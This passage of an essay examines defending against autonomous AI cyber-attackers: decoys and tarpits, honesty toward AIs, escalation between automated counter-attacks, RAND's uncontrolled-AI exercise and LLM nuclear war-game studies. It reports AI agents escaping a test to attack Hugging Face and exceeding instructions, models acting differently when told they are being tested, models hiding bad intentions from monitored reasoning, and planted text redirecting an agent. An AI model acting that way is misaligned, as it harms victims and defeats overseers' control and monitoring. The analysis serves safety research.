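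The people who launch autonomous systems are also responsible for errors. OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory server offline, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act's main offences require intent or knowledge, which would be hard to prove here, but OpenAI could still morally owe its victims compensation, as Feinberg's hiker does.

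### Can an AI be wronged?

Most of the milder defences deceive the attacking agent. If the agent has no experiences or interests, this cannot wrong the agent, though it may wrong people who rely on the false information. Most defenders assume the agent has neither, and nobody has shown otherwise. But *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have the kind of agency that matters morally.

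Even if agents could be wronged, a decoy might not wrong one that was breaking into a computer. A homeowner who leaves a light on to deter burglars deceives them without wronging them. The comparison is weaker for an agent that did not choose its task, or whose operator lied to it about the task, as GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude, because such an agent is more like a blameless threat than a burglar. Even then, a false password would be a very small injury, and the defender could hardly owe the agent a real password.

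A tarpit would be harder to justify if the agent could suffer, because of the endless, pointless work rather than the deception. A defender who takes this possibility seriously could end the trap once it has served its purpose, which loses little if staff have already secured the target. This precaution would address an unproven harm and should not take priority over protecting people.

### Deception and later trust

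A more practical objection to deceiving AI systems, whether or not they have experiences, is that people may one day need an AI to believe them. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers offer a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developers') something it wants in return for revealing its goals or cooperating. Such an offer is useless if the AI expects a trick. In *Being Honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden therefore urges developers to build a reputation for honesty before they need it.

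Security deception works by creating doubt, which such offers would then have to overcome. Tracebit's newsletter quotes OpenAI's August recommendation that other defenders use decoys because "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". An agent that has learned to suspect every password may also suspect a genuine warning. If Hugging Face had left a message saying that the agents had escaped from their test and were attacking a real company, the message would have looked much like the appeals that Heckel's agents ignored.

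AI companies also use deception, and their credibility matters most for any future deal. Tracebit notes that Anthropic uses honeypots in its security programme and that Google DeepMind has proposed them for detecting misaligned agents. Developers also test models in invented situations, because giving a model a real chance to cause a disaster would be too dangerous. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against the need for such tests.

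A bank's honeypot need not damage an AI developer's reputation, since the bank never promised to be truthful to intruders. People trust their doctors despite receiving fraudulent emails every day, but they can usually tell a doctor from a fraudster, which a language model often cannot do.

Finnveden suggests that a developer could reserve a phrase for statements it guarantees to be true. To stop others from copying the phrase, the developer could remove it from everything outsiders send to its models. This might preserve a trusted channel between the developer and the models it hosts, even if honeypots became common. It would not help a victim send a truthful message to an attacking agent, because the developer would filter out the victim's use of the phrase too, and an attacker running a downloaded model could block the entire message.

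## How counter-attacks can escalate

A counter-attack can start a conflict that does more damage than the original attack. Two automated systems may keep attacking each other with more force each time. A government may mistake a defensive act for an attack on its country. Someone may also provoke a defender into attacking an innocent party, who then retaliates.

### When automated systems answer each other

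Suppose a company's defence system detects an attack from another network and automatically attacks that network in return. The other network has a similar system, which treats this as a new attack and responds. The two systems keep attacking each other because their rules tell them to, without any person deciding that they should.

If each side answers with 1.2 times the force it received, an attack with a force of 1 gets a reply of 1.2, which gets a reply of 1.44. Each exchange (one reply from each side) therefore multiplies the force by 1.44, and ten exchanges multiply it by about 38. If each side instead answers with 0.8 times the force it received, the force falls to about 1% of its original level after ten exchanges.

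The two sides may also respond differently. If one answers with *a* times the force it received and the other with *b* times, an attack that starts with force *F* has this force after *n* exchanges:

F · (a · b)ⁿ

| One side's ratio | Other side's ratio | Change per exchange | Force after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1.44 | 38 times the original |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | × 1.2 | 6 times the original |
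| 1.2 | 0.8 | × 0.96 | two-thirds of the original |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | × 0.64 | 1% of the original |

One restrained side can therefore end the fight, but only if its restraint outweighs the other side's aggression.

The model represents force as a single number, although stealing a file and shutting down a power station differ in kind. It also assumes that every attack succeeds, that neither side runs out of targets, and that the ratios never change. But a government might ignore ten small intrusions and respond to the eleventh with missiles because that one killed someone.

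Financial markets have already had a loop of this kind. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices over about 36 minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of a "flash war", in which automated defences attack each other too quickly for people to step in. The market recovered quickly, but deaths in a flash war would be irreversible.

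### Delay, caps and human approval

During the flash crash, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one heavily sold contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Two hostile networks have no shared exchange that could impose such a pause, so at least one side has to build one into its own system.

A delay slows the escalation but doesn't change how much stronger each reply is than the last. If each reply takes one second, ten exchanges take 20 seconds. If one side waits 30 minutes before each reply, the same ten exchanges take at least five hours, which gives officials time to call each other. But if nobody uses that time, the force still grows 38-fold over the ten exchanges.

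A cap limits the force used but may not end the fight. Suppose both sides answer with 1.2 times the force they received, but one side never uses more than 3 units. The other side's replies never exceed 3.6, so one side's cap limits both. They could still exchange attacks of 3 and 3.6 units indefinitely. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that current systems lack safeguards to limit escalation between interacting agents.

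Requiring human approval for each reply can end the loop. If a reviewer on one side has a 20% chance of rejecting each proposed reply, independent of the other decisions, the chance that all ten of that side's replies go ahead is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real reviewers may reject fewer, because someone with seconds to decide and only the machine's report of events will probably approve whatever it recommends.

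Waiting is also risky, since an AI agent can steal from a cloud account in minutes. A defender can avoid most of this risk by automating only the actions it takes inside its own network. Its system could block connections and revoke passwords immediately, but need a person's approval to touch anyone else's machine. Blocking an attacker isn't a counter-attack, so it gives the other side's system little to respond to.

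The system also needs a rule for when no reviewer responds in time. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, reports that OpenAI now requires its staff to pause any agent activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. A counter-attack system could likewise do nothing further until someone approves.

### A defensive act mistaken for an attack

Escalation can also begin with a single defensive act. Suppose country A traces an attack to a server in country B, and A's officials enter the server to disable the attacker's program. B's security staff discover the intrusion. They can see that a foreign government got in but not why, because stopping an attack and preparing sabotage may involve the same first steps. If B assumes that A is preparing sabotage, it may break into A's networks to be ready for a conflict. A then discovers that intrusion and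 takes it as proof that B was responsible for the original attack.

States often break into one another's networks to learn about threats, and the target cannot easily tell this apart from preparation for an attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan described this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016).

Two restrained governments can escalate a conflict by overestimating each other's attacks. Suppose each means to answer with 0.9 times the force it received but overestimates that force by 30%. Each then answers with 1.17 times the real force, and after ten responses from each side the force has grown about 23-fold, although both governments believe they are reducing it.

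AI agents add to the danger because they may act in ways their own government never ordered. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled operations below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the usual steps in between. It also raises the question of how a state would react to an attack on its AI infrastructure, which may serve both its military and its economy. A defender who disables a rented server could hit such infrastructure without knowing it.

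### Provoked counter-attacks

Automatic retaliation also lets an outsider start a fight between two other parties. The outsider takes over one of the intended victim's machines, then uses it to attack a defender known to strike back. The defender's system traces the attack to the victim's machine and retaliates. The victim, who doesn't know about the first attack, mistakes the retaliation for an unprovoked attack and responds. If each side answers with more force than it receives, the fight will grow without further action by the outsider.

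Hackers already have the skills for the early steps. In 2019, British and American intelligence agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' infrastructure and used it for its own spying. A victim who traced those attacks could easily have blamed Iran. In February 2018, malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korean hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The security company Kaspersky exposed the false clues the following month, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

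In both cases, the hackers may have wanted only to avoid blame, not to provoke retaliation against Iran or North Korea. But investigators needed time to discover the deception, and an automated system that struck back within seconds would have acted on the false evidence. Someone who did want to provoke retaliation would only need false evidence that satisfied the system's rules, and could test those rules first with small attacks.

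A provoker might also redirect the defender's agent. An article on Just Security lists exploitation by adversaries among the ways an operator could lose control of a cyber agent. If a counter-attack agent reads files on the machine it enters, the provoker could plant text there that names a third party's network as the real source of the attack.

Requiring defenders to confirm who controls a machine before attacking it would stop many of these schemes. But defenders could rarely confirm this in time to interrupt an attack, so the requirement would also prevent most automatic retaliation.

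### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how much a government's response can depend on whom it blames. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times in 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time, and published the results that October. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to advise the president on how to respond. Some had held such posts in government.

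In the first of two turns, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
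| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Fear of further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action. A government that wrongly blamed China for an uncontrolled AI's attack could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

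They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Such steps could give investigators time without threatening anyone.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Every group wanted to counter-attack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer also considered. Participants suggested setting up a private communication channel with China before any such crisis.

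The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. RAND designed it to find gaps in planning, and each run lasted two hours. In three of the four runs, most participants were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the runs could not show whether a mistaken accusation would have led to war.

### Language models in simulated crises

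In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented nations. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

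Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Each model used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons in a majority of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

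Payne also tested misreading by having the simulation occasionally replace a model's move with a more aggressive one. Only the model that made the move was told, so its opponent couldn't know it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

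GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests that a model that seems cautious in an ordinary test may not be cautious under time pressure. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, unlike Payne's games. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and no model chose a strike in more than 2%.

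The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could not rely on a model that changes its answer when asked again. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

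### Whether simulated play predicts real decisions

A model that launches a nuclear strike in a game may treat the strike as a game move rather than a real decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language has no bearing on the military situation.

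A model may also behave better because its input indicates that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied the forecast chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt included an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

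That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models, but adding it made civilian casualties the largest influence for 12. Ordinary safety tests could therefore make models look more peaceful than they would be in use, and war games could make them look more violent, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a model would escalate in a real crisis.

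People also behave differently in games, so a comparison with human players would help, but Jensen and colleagues did not include one. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models could be more aggressive. In all these experiments, the models acted as leaders or their advisers. None of the experiments tested two automated network defences against each other, which is the situation most likely to produce the response loop.

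In the experiments, small changes in wording, language or time pressure changed the models' decisions, and a defender could not foresee all such details in a real attack. This is a good reason to require approval before these models launch counter-attacks, even though the experiments cannot predict how often the models would go wrong.

### The case for visible counter-measures

Supporters of counter-attacks argue that restraint is also dangerous, because an attacker who never suffers consequences has little reason to stop. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that cyber defences alone have not been enough, and that holding attackers accountable, with a credible threat of punishment, would help deter them. A counter-attack might also shorten an attack by disabling the equipment used to carry it out.

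States have used cyber operations against one another for decades, but open escalation has been rare. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and most of it was limited. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Iran did not openly retaliate for the cyberattack, which may have been a substitute for something more dangerous.

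Public opinion may help limit escalation. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. States still sometimes respond to hacking with force. In May 2019, for example, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging fire.

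This record is stronger evidence that cyber operations rarely cause wars than that retaliation deters attacks, since states continued to spy on and sabotage one another throughout the period. Many operations remain secret, so researchers may be missing some exchanges that escalated. Secrecy may also encourage restraint, because a government that can plausibly deny that anything happened is under less pressure to respond. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about deniable conflicts fought through other countries or groups.

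Most of this restraint came from people who had time to think. Officials could investigate an intrusion for weeks, decide that it was espionage and quietly repair the damage. An automated system that strikes back within seconds leaves no time for this. Governments are becoming more interested in such systems. Another article on Just Security reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use AI agents for network "defense and disruption".

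As long as people decide whether to use bombs or missiles, the record is still of some use in judging whether a fast exchange between networks would become a war. It is much less useful for judging how far the exchange could grow inside the networks before those people find out. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that autonomous systems might help by giving leaders more time to decide, though they might also give them less. For example, a system that quickly contains an attack can relieve the pressure to retaliate.

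### Can an autonomous attacker be deterred?

Deterrence works on someone who expects punishment and wants to avoid it. This can be true of a criminal or a state that runs an attacking agent, although using stolen accounts and hijacked machines makes them less likely to be caught. A company whose agents might escape can also be deterred, for example by the prospect of paying for the damage.

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, including the attack on Hugging Face. They found nothing that corresponded to deterrence in the classical sense, which depends on expecting punishment. The agents themselves bore none of the consequences, which fell on developers, their partners and victims. The study covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show that no agent would ever respond to a threat.

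Information sometimes changed agents' behaviour where punishment had no obvious role. Anthropic found that cues about whether a target was authorised significantly reduced how often Opus 4.7 attacked. A developer can use this to keep its own agents within limits, but a criminal will tell the agent that it has permission. A victim's objection carries less weight, as Heckel's appeals to attacking agents showed.

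An agent may also give up because success looks unlikely, as several models did after reading Tracebit's fake test report. Security researchers call this deterrence by denial. An important advantage over retaliation is that nobody outside the defender's network gets hurt. But a persistent model such as Astra may keep going, and an operator can restart an agent that stops.

Punishing an AI during training can make matters worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models for revealing bad intentions in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide those intentions and kept misbehaving.

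An uncontrolled AI like the one in RAND's exercise might be easier to threaten if its goals depended on its survival. But a threat of deletion could also persuade it to make more copies of itself or attack first. The defenders would need a way to communicate with it. The AI in the exercise never communicated, and participants wanted experts to work out its motives. The defenders would also have to give it a reason to comply. If they intended to delete every copy whatever it did, it would have nothing to gain by holding back.
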